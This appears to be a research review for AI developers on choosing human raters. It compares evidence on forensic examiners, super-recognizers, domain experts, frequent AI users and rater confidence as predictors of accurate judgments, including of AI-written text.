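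Accurate examiners also need to see the right material. In a study summarised by CSAFE (2025), a forensic research centre at Iowa State University, examiners made no false matches and missed the correct candidate only twice when the computer search had returned it. But they reported no match for 41% of the test prints even though the source was in the database, apparently because the search often hadn't returned it.

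### Years of service

Half of the handwriting examiners in a study by Hicklin and colleagues had at least 16 years of experience. The researchers looked for links between performance and 27 features of the examiners' backgrounds, and found no support for a link with years of experience, education or how often they did this work. They did find a difference between the 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and hadn't testified in court during it, and the 23 who didn't meet that standard. The five examiners with the highest rates of false matches were all in the less trained group.

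This doesn't establish that training made examiners better at telling whether two samples came from the same writer. The less trained examiners gave definite verdicts 60% of the time and the better trained only 35%, so the less trained group gave more correct definite verdicts as well as more wrong ones. When examiners definitely attributed a sample to the known writer, they were right 95.2% of the time in the better trained group and 89.6% in the less trained group. Caution alone could produce that difference, since examiners who give definite verdicts only on the clearest cases will be right more often when they do. The examiners also weren't randomly assigned to their training. Even so, the study gives a developer more reason to ask how someone was trained than how long they have been working.

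### Faces, voices and untrained talent

Expertise in one kind of comparison doesn't seem to transfer to another. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) gave several groups a difficult test of whether two photographs show the same person. Forensic face specialists were more accurate than both students and fingerprint examiners, who also compare images professionally.

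Another group, super-recognizers, did well without professional training. They have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, but *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) explains that researchers don't agree on exactly who counts as one. Neuropsychologists want to understand the full range of face recognition ability, while forensic researchers want people who can do police and security work, and the two fields select super-recognizers differently.

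In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognizers took two tests based on professional work. In one, they decided whether pairs of images showed the same person. The other imitated the work of passport officers, who check a photograph against a list of candidates found by face recognition software.

| Test | Super-recognizers | Forensic examiners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
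| Matching pairs | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| Searching a list of candidates | 76% | 69% | 46% |

The super-recognizers clearly outperformed the students. Their lead over the forensic examiners wasn't statistically significant, but the study included only seven super-recognizers, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction.

Similar accuracy can come from different ways of judging. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that forensic examiners used the full seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognizers' answers clustered near the confident ends. The examiners also agreed with one another more than the super-recognizers did. Training may explain this, perhaps by teaching people a common way to express the strength of evidence.

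Super-recognizers are also better than people of typical ability at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from two experiments with 283 super-recognizers and 381 people of typical ability. The task is hard because people often judge the synthetic faces to be more realistic than the real ones. Participants judged whether a face was real or AI-generated, not its honesty or quality. The advantage may not last, because the faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and newer generators may leave fewer visible flaws.

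Work on voices is less advanced. The programme of IAFPA (2025), the annual conference of forensic voice researchers, included a study on identifying "voice super-recognizers" in law enforcement and another on whether expertise helps people recognise synthetic voices. Rhodes and colleagues from the Forensic Voice Centre in York also described there how they test their own staff. They give analysts recordings like those in real cases, but with a known transcript, and compare the analysts' transcripts with the known words and with transcripts by ordinary listeners. The comparison with ordinary listeners matters because a court only needs an expert who can hear more than a jury would.

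### When experience becomes skill

Psychologists commonly explain that experience builds skill when the material contains valid cues and people find out promptly when they are wrong. Fingerprints contain a lot of detail that reveals whether they match. Lies contain little evidence of deception, and Hartwig and Bond attributed most of people's difficulty in detecting them to weak cues. Inadequate feedback is another reason people fail to detect lies, according to Paul Ekman. Bond and DePaulo write that people discover some lies only well after hearing them. A police officer who wrongly disbelieves an innocent person may never find out.

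Hauch and colleagues' analysis offers a rough test of this explanation, because some courses taught cues, some gave feedback and some did both. Telling people whether each judgment was right raised accuracy by 0.19 standard deviations, or by 0.06 once the researchers removed one unusually successful study. Teaching cues in voice and body language raised it by 0.21. Three studies that combined these cues with feedback found gains of 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people who learn only that they were wrong can't tell which cue misled them. These results fit the idea that people need both cues and feedback, but three studies with such different results can't establish how large the combined benefit is.

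Forensic examiners have valid cues, but real cases rarely give them prompt feedback, so they fit less well than they first appear to. Tangen and colleagues used simulated crime-scene prints because the true origin of genuine ones is unknown. An examiner who wrongly excludes a suspect may, like the police officer, never learn of the mistake. Examiners also don't always sense when they are wrong. They made 23 definite but wrong attributions on one pair of handwriting samples from twins, and in 19 of these the examiner had rated the comparison "easy" or easier.

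If examiners learn from feedback, they probably get most of it in training and in tests with known answers. This would explain why formal training predicted performance in handwriting comparison and years of service didn't. Another possible explanation is that examiners improve quickly at first and then level off, so those with 26 years of practice are little better than those with 16. Neither explanation gives much reason to prefer the most senior person.

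The same reasoning applies to people who rate AI. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code can see within seconds whether it works and learn from a wrong guess. Someone who judges whether a chatbot is being honest has weak cues and usually can't find out whether the judgment was right. Unless the developer includes gold items, whose correct ratings are already known, and tells raters how they did, that person could rate thousands of answers without improving.

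Super-recognizers are a different kind of exception, because they match trained examiners without the training. Nearly everyone gets everyday feedback about faces, for example when they greet a stranger by mistake, but few people become super-recognizers. Natural ability must therefore account for much of their skill, although it too needs valid cues.

### Why examiners still differ

Valid cues and professional training don't make examiners equally accurate. One fingerprint examiner out of 156 made most of the false matches in the 2025 study. Eight of the 86 handwriting examiners made 61 of the 114 definite false matches, and one of them made 12. Luck would not produce this pattern. The handwriting examiners averaged about 1.3 false matches each. If they had all been equally prone to false matches, only about a quarter would have made none, but about half made none.

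Some of the variation comes from where examiners set their thresholds. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners to individual, unstated standards for how much evidence a verdict needs. In the handwriting study, three of the 70 examiners who completed at least half of the comparisons never gave a definite verdict, and two gave no conclusion most of the time. Two examiners looking at the same samples chose the same answer only 40% of the time but directly contradicted each other in 1.2% of cases, so they mostly disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

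Examiners aren't perfectly consistent with themselves either. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". In the handwriting study, examiners repeated 68% of their answers exactly.

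Thresholds can't explain all the differences between examiners. One handwriting examiner gave a definite verdict on every comparison and made only two mistakes. Another also gave mostly definite verdicts but wrongly matched 24% of the non-matching samples. The two were about equally willing to give definite verdicts, so they must have differed in how well they could tell the samples apart, as the lens model would predict when cues are strong.

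Valid cues and feedback can help explain why a profession is accurate on average, but they don't show which members are accurate. Commenting in Medical Xpress (2018) on Phillips and colleagues' face study, David White called the variation between examiners a problem because courts commonly hear from only one. A developer who has a single specialist check each AI answer would take a similar risk.

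## Subject knowledge and experience with AI

Subject knowledge should help a rater notice that an AI's answer is wrong, and experience with AI should help them recognise how such systems typically write and fail. A rater may have only one of these. For example, a doctor may know the right dose of a drug but rarely use a chatbot, while a copy editor who cleans up AI-written text every day may know nothing about drugs. The evidence on the two kinds of expertise is hard to compare, because researchers have mainly tested how well specialists judge the quality of answers and how well experienced AI users can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

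### Specialists and ordinary raters

MultiPref, a 2024 dataset, allows a direct comparison between experts and ordinary crowdworkers. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how far experts and crowdworkers agreed. For each pair of answers, raters could prefer one or call a tie. To avoid settling disagreements within a group, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and preferred opposite answers on 9.2%. These were probably the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

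These figures don't measure the crowdworkers' error rate, because MultiPref has no independent right answers. Even the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset. Their agreement on the other half isn't impressive, since they would agree on somewhat over a third by chance.

Jha also analysed MT-Bench, in which the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts compared some of the same pairs of answers. Where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. These two knowledgeable groups therefore differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. The tasks weren't the same, but the similarity suggests that much of the gap in MultiPref may have little to do with expertise.

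The choice of raters may still affect training. MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order because many of their differences cancelled out in the averages. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it could pick up differences that don't show in the ranking. Jha didn't train reward models to test this, but he did test three AI raters. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who replaces people with an AI rater may therefore get judgments closer to those of crowdworkers.

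Medical studies show a clearer contrast between specialists and laypeople. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated every answer that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and scored ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

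The laypeople may not have missed the differences, because the two groups rated different things. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated whether the answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and practical. Three answers can be equally easy to read and still differ in accuracy. These qualities may even conflict, since laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. However, laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The physicians agreed with one another only moderately.

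Patients and doctors may also apply different standards. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, patients compared AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with adequate clinical care. Patients tended to trust answers that seemed helpful and responsive, and physicians looked for accuracy and appropriate warnings. A patient who finds an answer helpful and a doctor who finds it incomplete could therefore both be right. The study can't show which group judged better because they didn't rate the same answers.

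*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports trust ratings of 4.00 out of 5 from five people with a medical background and 4.02 from five people without one. However, the study's average scores for ease of understanding are consistent with each other only if the medical group supplied one or two of the 49 ratings, so the similar trust ratings are very weak evidence about whether medical background affects trust.

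The best reason to hire specialists is that they might catch errors other raters miss, but these comparisons don't measure how often that happens. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, and nobody asked the laypeople to look for invented facts. A proper test would give both groups answers with known errors.

Specialist knowledge can help in individual cases. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scientists tested a system that answers questions about research papers. One noticed a contradiction that arose because the system hadn't recognised that two states were mutually exclusive. Someone new to the field would have had little reason to object. But developers need to check that raters have the knowledge they claim. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who called themselves experts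 in English did no better than others on a language task.

### People who work with AI-written text

Experience with AI can make a large difference to how well raters judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications and had a language model write a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. Raters judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60, each half human-written, and explained each verdict. The researchers never told them whether they were right.

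The researchers also made the task progressively harder. The first two batches used ordinary output from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third used GPT-4o articles that the model had paraphrased. The fourth came from o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model that the raters hadn't encountered before. For the last batch, the researchers used the raters' explanations to compile a guide to the signs of AI writing, then told o1-pro to avoid those signs, a tactic known as humanising.

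Four people who didn't use AI for writing judged the first batch. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but mistook about 52% of the human articles for AI, for a d′ of only about 0.1. Five people who frequently used AI for writing caught 92.7% and mistook about 3% of the human articles for AI. Their d′ was about 3.3, not far below the 3.9 of the fingerprint examiners described earlier. These five went on to judge all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

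The table shows the percentage of AI articles each of the five caught in each batch, and the percentage of human articles they wrongly attributed to AI overall.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | Human articles misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| Rater 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 | 12 |
| Rater 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
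| Rater 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Rater 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 |

The five raters had to pass a test, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use is what makes people accurate. Only one of them came from the original group of five, and the other four people in that group scored near chance. To find more people like that one rater, Russell and colleagues recruited ten frequent users with professional experience in writing or editing. The recruits first judged five difficult articles, and the five who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the first batch. Four of those reached the required 90%.

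The five raters therefore had to score well on the first batch to be in the study. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the raters were individually right on about 90% of them, so they clearly had real skill. But most of the ten recruits didn't qualify, even though they all had the relevant experience. Some may just have been unlucky on the five-article test. A developer who hired frequent users without testing them should still expect a more mixed group than the published results suggest.

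How people use AI probably matters more than how much they use it. One of the four people who scored near chance used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but worked in finance and operations and didn't use them for writing. The other three had writing or editing jobs but had rarely or never used AI. People who edit AI-written text have to pay attention to its wording and know that an AI wrote it, so they see many correctly labelled examples. This would explain why they improve without formal training, although the groups are too small to separate the effects of using AI, editing for a living and natural talent.

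### The cues that experienced raters used

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the five raters' explanations by the cues they mentioned. Vocabulary appeared in 53% of the explanations, including words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure appeared in 36%, including formulas such as "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. Raters also mentioned grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). Quotations in AI articles often sounded as if everyone spoke the same way.

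The inexperienced raters looked at some of the same features as the experienced raters but misread them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced raters knew which words AI overuses. The inexperienced raters also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. In the lens model's terms, the articles contained valid cues, but only the experienced raters had accurate beliefs about them. In lie detection, by contrast, the cues themselves are weak, so more accurate beliefs would help little.

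The five experienced raters didn't all rely on the same cues. Only one noticed that AI articles kept naming people Emily or Sarah, although at least one of these names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. The five gave 140 wrong verdicts in total, but three or more raters were wrong about the same article only once.

Experienced raters can also misjudge text from a new model. Rater 3 caught every Claude article but only 17% of the o1-pro ones and none of the humanised ones. The o1-pro articles often contained contractions and slang, which this rater took as signs of a human writer. The other four raters detected o1-pro articles well, though they hadn't seen the model's writing before. Still, a rater's past accuracy may poorly predict their accuracy on a new model, and the models in this study are now old.

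AI-written text still contains enough cues for software to detect it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current language models to identify AI-written text, using a simple prompt and no examples. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and misjudged only one of 9,687 human ones, which is about as good as the specialised detector Pangram. The models did nearly as well on stories too recent to have been in their training data. These results don't show that people can still find the cues, which may be too subtle for them.

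Cost weakens the case for hiring people to judge whether AI wrote a text. Russell and colleagues paid about $2.82 per judgment, so a panel of five would cost around $14,000 for 1,000 articles. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 texts with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27.

### Why language experts and other AI users did badly

Expertise in language didn't help linguists identify AI writing in a 2023 test. Matthew Kessler and Elliott Casal asked 72 experts, all reviewers for leading linguistics journals, to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of four research abstracts. The experts were right only 38.9% of the time, according to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Writing*. None got all four right, and 13% got all four wrong.

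The linguists did clearly worse than guessing, which is more surprising than the absence of a perfect score. If every linguist had the same 38.9% chance of judging each abstract correctly, only one or two of the 72 would be expected to get all four right, and about 14% would get all four wrong. The cues they used seem to have misled them, at least for these abstracts. Kessler said the linguists gave logical reasons for their verdicts, but the reasons weren't accurate or consistent.

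The contrast between Kessler and Casal's linguists and Russell and colleagues' raters fits the idea that people need experience with AI-written text as well as sensitivity to language. ChatGPT was still new in 2023, so few linguists could have had much practice with it. But the two tests also differed in other ways. Abstracts are short and follow strict conventions, so they show less of a writer's habits, and Kessler and Casal didn't first select the linguists who could do the task.

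Teaching experience seems to help only a little in recognising AI-written essays. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which teachers tried to tell AI essays from those of students learning English. New teachers generally couldn't. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, apparently because they didn't realise that an AI could imitate a weak student.

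Using AI often isn't enough either. Milička and colleagues asked 254 Czech speakers to read pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and pick the human one. People who used AI more often were no more accurate. The passages were only about 100 words long, compared with several hundred in Russell and colleagues' study, and the question about AI use didn't distinguish editing AI prose from uses like asking for a recipe. People improved when the researchers told them after each pair whether they were right, which fits the earlier evidence on feedback and valid cues.

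Conversation tests have had similar results. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people chatted online with an unseen partner and then judged whether it was human. Those who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, but those who used chatbots more often were no more accurate than others. The effect of knowledge may not be reliable, since only age predicted accuracy in the follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024).

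### A correlation that may only reflect suspicion

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate news items on two sliders, one for whether a person or a machine had written the item and one for whether it was real or fake. As a group, participants gave human-written and machine-written items nearly the same source ratings. This seems to conflict with a second result, that people who said they were more familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of .35. The paper calls this familiarity "domain expertise".

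Both results could be true, because an average and a correlation measure different things. If half the participants scored 60% and the other half 40%, the group's average would be at chance, but a trait that separated the halves would predict accuracy very well. But this would require many people to do worse than guessing.

A likelier explanation is that about 98% of the news items were machine-written, so answering "machine" more often would raise a rater's score even without any ability to tell the sources apart. If two raters without that ability answered "machine" 70% and 30% of the time, they would score about 69% and 31% respectively. On a balanced set, both would score 50%. If people who know about fake news are more suspicious, their familiarity would correlate with accuracy here even if they were no better at telling the sources apart.

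*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, August 2026), a later paper from the same project, supports this explanation. It covers 504 participants and 2,438 judgments. Familiarity with fake news correlated at .20 with suspicion that a machine had written the text, but its correlations with accuracy were below .12. Even those small correlations could come from suspicion, because about 97% of the judgments again concerned machine-written text.

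The April paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants who each rated at least five items, but that many participants would have made at least 5,270 judgments. The correlation of .35 also appears in a January paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which had only 154 participants and 918 judgments. Two other correlations are identical in both papers, so the April paper may repeat results from the smaller sample.

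The finding that people couldn't tell the sources apart is uncertain too. If the judgments were as unbalanced as the items, only about 46 of them concerned human-written news, so the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. This evidence doesn't justify choosing raters by their familiarity with fake news. A balanced test that scored discrimination and response bias separately would show whether people familiar with fake news are better raters or only more suspicious.

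### Recognising AI text is not the same as judging it

Being able to tell whether an AI wrote a text doesn't show that a rater can judge its honesty or quality. Russell and colleagues' raters relied mostly on style, and the researchers didn't check whether the articles were accurate. An AI answer can contain the word "testament", three neat examples and a cheerful conclusion and still be correct. In ordinary RLHF, raters already know that an AI wrote the answers, so they learn nothing new by recognising its style. Recognising it could even make their ratings less accurate if they marked down correct answers for sounding like AI.

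In the news studies, people may have confused whether an item was true with whether a machine wrote it. In the August paper, participants correctly attributed 58.6% of fake AI-written items to a machine, but only 44.6% of truthful ones. They may have taken falsehood as a sign of AI. Over a session, people's accuracy at identifying fake news fell from 71% in their first ten judgments to 61% in judgments 21 to 30, while their accuracy about the source stayed at around 56%. This comparison is exploratory, since those who kept going may have differed from those who stopped early.

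Experience with AI might still help people judge quality if it teaches them where these systems tend to fail. For example, language models sometimes invent references or get their details wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* attributes an oversight by its scientists partly to their unfamiliarity with this problem and partly to the effort of checking references in limited time. A doctor who didn't know that chatbots can invent references could confirm that one gave the right dose but miss that the study it cited doesn't exist.

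## Confidence

A rater's confidence is easier to measure than their expertise, because they can report it themselves without a test or a CV. A developer could use confidence in two ways. They could hire generally confident people, which makes sense only if confident raters are more accurate than hesitant ones (a relationship between raters). Or they could ask for a confidence rating with every judgment and trust the most confident judgments, which makes sense only if each rater is more accurate on the items they feel surer about (a relationship within a rater).

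Either relationship can exist without the other. The four raters below are invented. Each judges 100 answers and states the chance that each judgment is right. The table splits each rater's judgments into a more confident half and a less confident half.

| Rater | Surer half: confidence | Surer half: correct | Less sure half: confidence | Less sure half: correct | Overall confidence | Overall correct |
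|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 85% | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 80% | 55% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| D | 65% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Rater A is far more confident than rater B but no more accurate, although both are more accurate when they feel more confident than usual. Rater C is both more confident and more accurate than rater D, but neither is more accurate when more confident than usual. A developer who kept only judgments with at least 80% confidence would keep all of A's, including those that are right only 60% of the time, and discard B's most accurate ones. It would be better to compare the confidence in each judgment with that rater's usual confidence.

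*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in confidence. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Resolution is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In Koriat's example, someone who is right 60% of the time reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 89% in every wrong one. They are badly overconfident but have perfect resolution. A developer choosing which judgments to trust mainly needs raters with good resolution, since the developer can correct for overconfidence after measuring it.

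### Confidence in detecting lies

Confident people don't seem to be better at detecting lies. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of .04 between raters' confidence and their accuracy, which wasn't significantly different from zero. A later, larger meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer also found no significant relationship.

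The correlation could hardly have been large, because raters differ so little in this ability. Eyewitnesses can differ much more. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* reports that their confidence and accuracy are strongly related when some witnesses had a much better chance than others to remember the culprit.

DePaulo and colleagues also found that raters felt more confident when they judged a message truthful, whether or not it was. They were more confident about actual truths than about actual lies, perhaps only because they judged more of the truths truthful. If people who rate AI answers behave the same way, a developer who keeps only confident verdicts will keep too many verdicts of "honest". Men were more confident than women, so hiring confident raters would tend to favour men, with no sign that it would improve accuracy.

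Each rater may still be more accurate when more confident, as signal detection theory predicts. If people feel surer the further their impression of a statement is from their threshold for calling it a lie, their more confident judgments should be right more often. The table shows how much more often for an unbiased rater when half the statements are lies and confidence depends only on that distance.

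| Discrimination (d′) | All judgments correct | Least confident tenth correct | Most confident tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 52% | 90% |
| 2 | 84% | 55% | Over 99% |

*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* starts from the same theory and reports that, when people decided someone was lying, their high-confidence decisions were more accurate than their low-confidence ones. It argues that earlier researchers missed this because they correlated each person's average confidence with the share of lies that person caught, which shows only whether more confident people catch more lies.

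But Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence-accuracy relation*, reanalysed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants and found no relationship between confidence and accuracy in any of them, whichever measure they used. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because with a d′ of 0.2, which is typical of lie detection, even an ideal use of confidence would raise accuracy only to about 60% on the tenth of judgments that raters were most confident about.

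### Confidence about AI-made reviews

People can also feel fairly sure while doing no better than chance. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from AI-generated ones in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They used 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 fake ones written by OpenAI's o1 model. To make the fakes convincing, they studied thousands of real reviews, then told the model to vary the length, keep the tone casual and include about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

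The participants were 288 UK adults, sampled to reflect the population's age, sex and ethnicity. Each read all 50 reviews in random order, called each one real or fake and gave a confidence rating, without receiving feedback. On average they were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fake ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.04 and a strong bias towards answering "real".

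Their average confidence was 67. Meng and colleagues call this overconfidence, and it probably was, but the instructions asked only for a "confidence level", so someone who answered 67 may have meant "fairly sure" rather than "right two times out of three".

Participants who were more confident or who spent longer on each review were no more accurate. Confidence was also unrelated to education or familiarity with language models. As in lie detection, participants had little skill for their confidence to reflect. On a 50-item test, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 8. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether each person was more accurate on the reviews they felt surer about. With d′ so close to zero, though, any such effect would have been tiny.

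Over the 50 reviews, accuracy rose slowly before levelling off at around 51.5%, while confidence fell by about 3 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that people developed rules of thumb but also became more aware of how hard the task was.

AI raters were worse in this respect. Seven language models from early 2025 judged the same reviews with an average confidence of about 86, and none got more than half of them right. Newer models are much better at recognising AI-written text, but a model's high confidence score still needs checking, as a person's does.

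### Eyewitnesses and the case for confidence

The best evidence that confidence predicts accuracy comes from police line-ups. An officer shows a witness a photograph of the suspect among photographs of "fillers", people known to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the witness's confidence is a useful guide to accuracy when the line-up is well run, although many US courts have come to treat it as nearly worthless. They count a line-up as well run if it is the first test of the witness's memory, the suspect doesn't stand out, the officer doesn't influence the choice and the witness states their confidence immediately.

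Most of Wixted and Wells's evidence comes from experiments in which adults watched a mock crime and then tried to pick the culprit out of a lineup. Wixted and Wells counted only identifications of the suspect, because police already know that a witness who picks a filler, a lineup member known to be innocent, is wrong. In 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale, these identifications were correct 63.7% of the time when confidence was 20 or below, and 97.1% of the time when it was 90 or above. Guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

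Earlier researchers had reported weak correlations between confidence and accuracy in similar experiments. Wixted and Wells obtained the original data from three of these experiments. The average correlation was only .37, but accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it depends on how widely the confidence ratings are spread. Suppose witnesses make half their identifications with 70% confidence and half with 80%, and are right exactly that often. The correlation is then only about .12. If the two levels were 50% and 100%, it would be .58. So a developer should look at how often raters are right at each level of confidence rather than rely on a single correlation.

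These figures also depend on how many line-ups contain the culprit, which was usually half in the experiments. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) cites an estimate of 35% for real line-ups in Houston. If witnesses there behaved like those in the experiments, about 95% of high-confidence identifications and 49% of low-confidence ones would be correct.

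It also matters when raters are asked how confident they are. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When Thompson first saw the photographs, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police told her she had chosen correctly. A rater who learns what colleagues or the developer think of an answer could become more certain in the same way without becoming more accurate. The Psychonomic Society's *Black-and-white?* suggests that confidence stated after a decision is also more informative than a prediction made beforehand, so developers should ask for it immediately after each judgment.

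### What the critics dispute

Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign but think that some researchers trust high confidence too much. Part of the dispute is about wrongful convictions. Citing research by Brandon Garrett, Wixted and Wells write that most of the exonerated people whom witnesses misidentified were at first identified with low confidence. Garrett and his coauthors say that the records can't support this claim. In 34 of the 161 such cases with trial records, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161.

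The critics also cite research on witnesses' general ability to recognise faces. Among people who were poor at it, those who said they were 100% confident were right only about 60% of the time. The weakest raters' confidence may therefore be the least trustworthy, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use confidence instead of testing raters.

Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, showed 1,055 children and adults a staged theft through a virtual-reality headset, then two line-ups. They concluded that high confidence didn't guarantee high accuracy, even when participants had seen the culprits for longer. Too few of the 213 adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot adults' accuracy against their confidence, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about children. Moore and colleagues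 also list earlier studies in which accuracy at high confidence fell below 95%, for example when adults saw the culprit from far away or took a long time to decide.

Wixted and Mickes reply that poor viewing conditions make high confidence rare, but that the few witnesses who express it are still very accurate. They found this pattern in the Houston line-ups and in an experiment with 6,230 people that simulated distances of up to 210 feet. The Houston result relies on a statistical model because nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, and Wixted and Mickes leave open what happens in extreme conditions. The adults in Moore and colleagues' study were seldom confident, as this reply predicts, but there were too few confident answers to test whether those answers were accurate.

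The two sides mostly disagree about how far to trust high confidence when conditions are bad. They disagree much less about whether confidence is informative when witnesses have a good memory of what they saw. This fits the signal detection table above, since Wixted and Mickes put d′ at about 2 for standard line-ups in the large experiment, roughly ten times the figure for lie detection. The comparison is loose because choosing among six faces differs from judging one statement.

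The line-up results don't show that confident people make better witnesses in general. Each witness usually makes only one or two identifications, and a confident witness may simply have had a better view.

### Why confidence follows the common answer

Confidence can also follow the popular answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the 1970s, Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, had people guess the meanings of words in languages they didn't know, such as which of two words meant "beautiful" and which "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54% for the least confident guesses to 66% for the most confident. Koriat then added many words that most people got wrong, and for those words the more confident guesses were more likely to be wrong. Confidence had predicted accuracy at first because the popular answer was correct for most of the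 original words.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested this idea by giving 41 students 105 general knowledge questions with two possible answers each. Koriat deliberately included many misleading questions, sorted the questions by whether a clear majority had chosen the right answer, then calculated how closely each student's confidence followed their accuracy.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Average correlation within each student |
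|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 35 | .47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | .04 |
| Majority wrong | 13 | −.24 |
| All questions | 105 | .24 |

On the questions that most students got wrong, only 23% of answers were correct, but average confidence was 69%. The more accurate half of the students were slightly more confident overall (72% against 68%), so confidence was also modestly related to accuracy across students. But both halves tended to be surer of their wrong answers when the majority was wrong.

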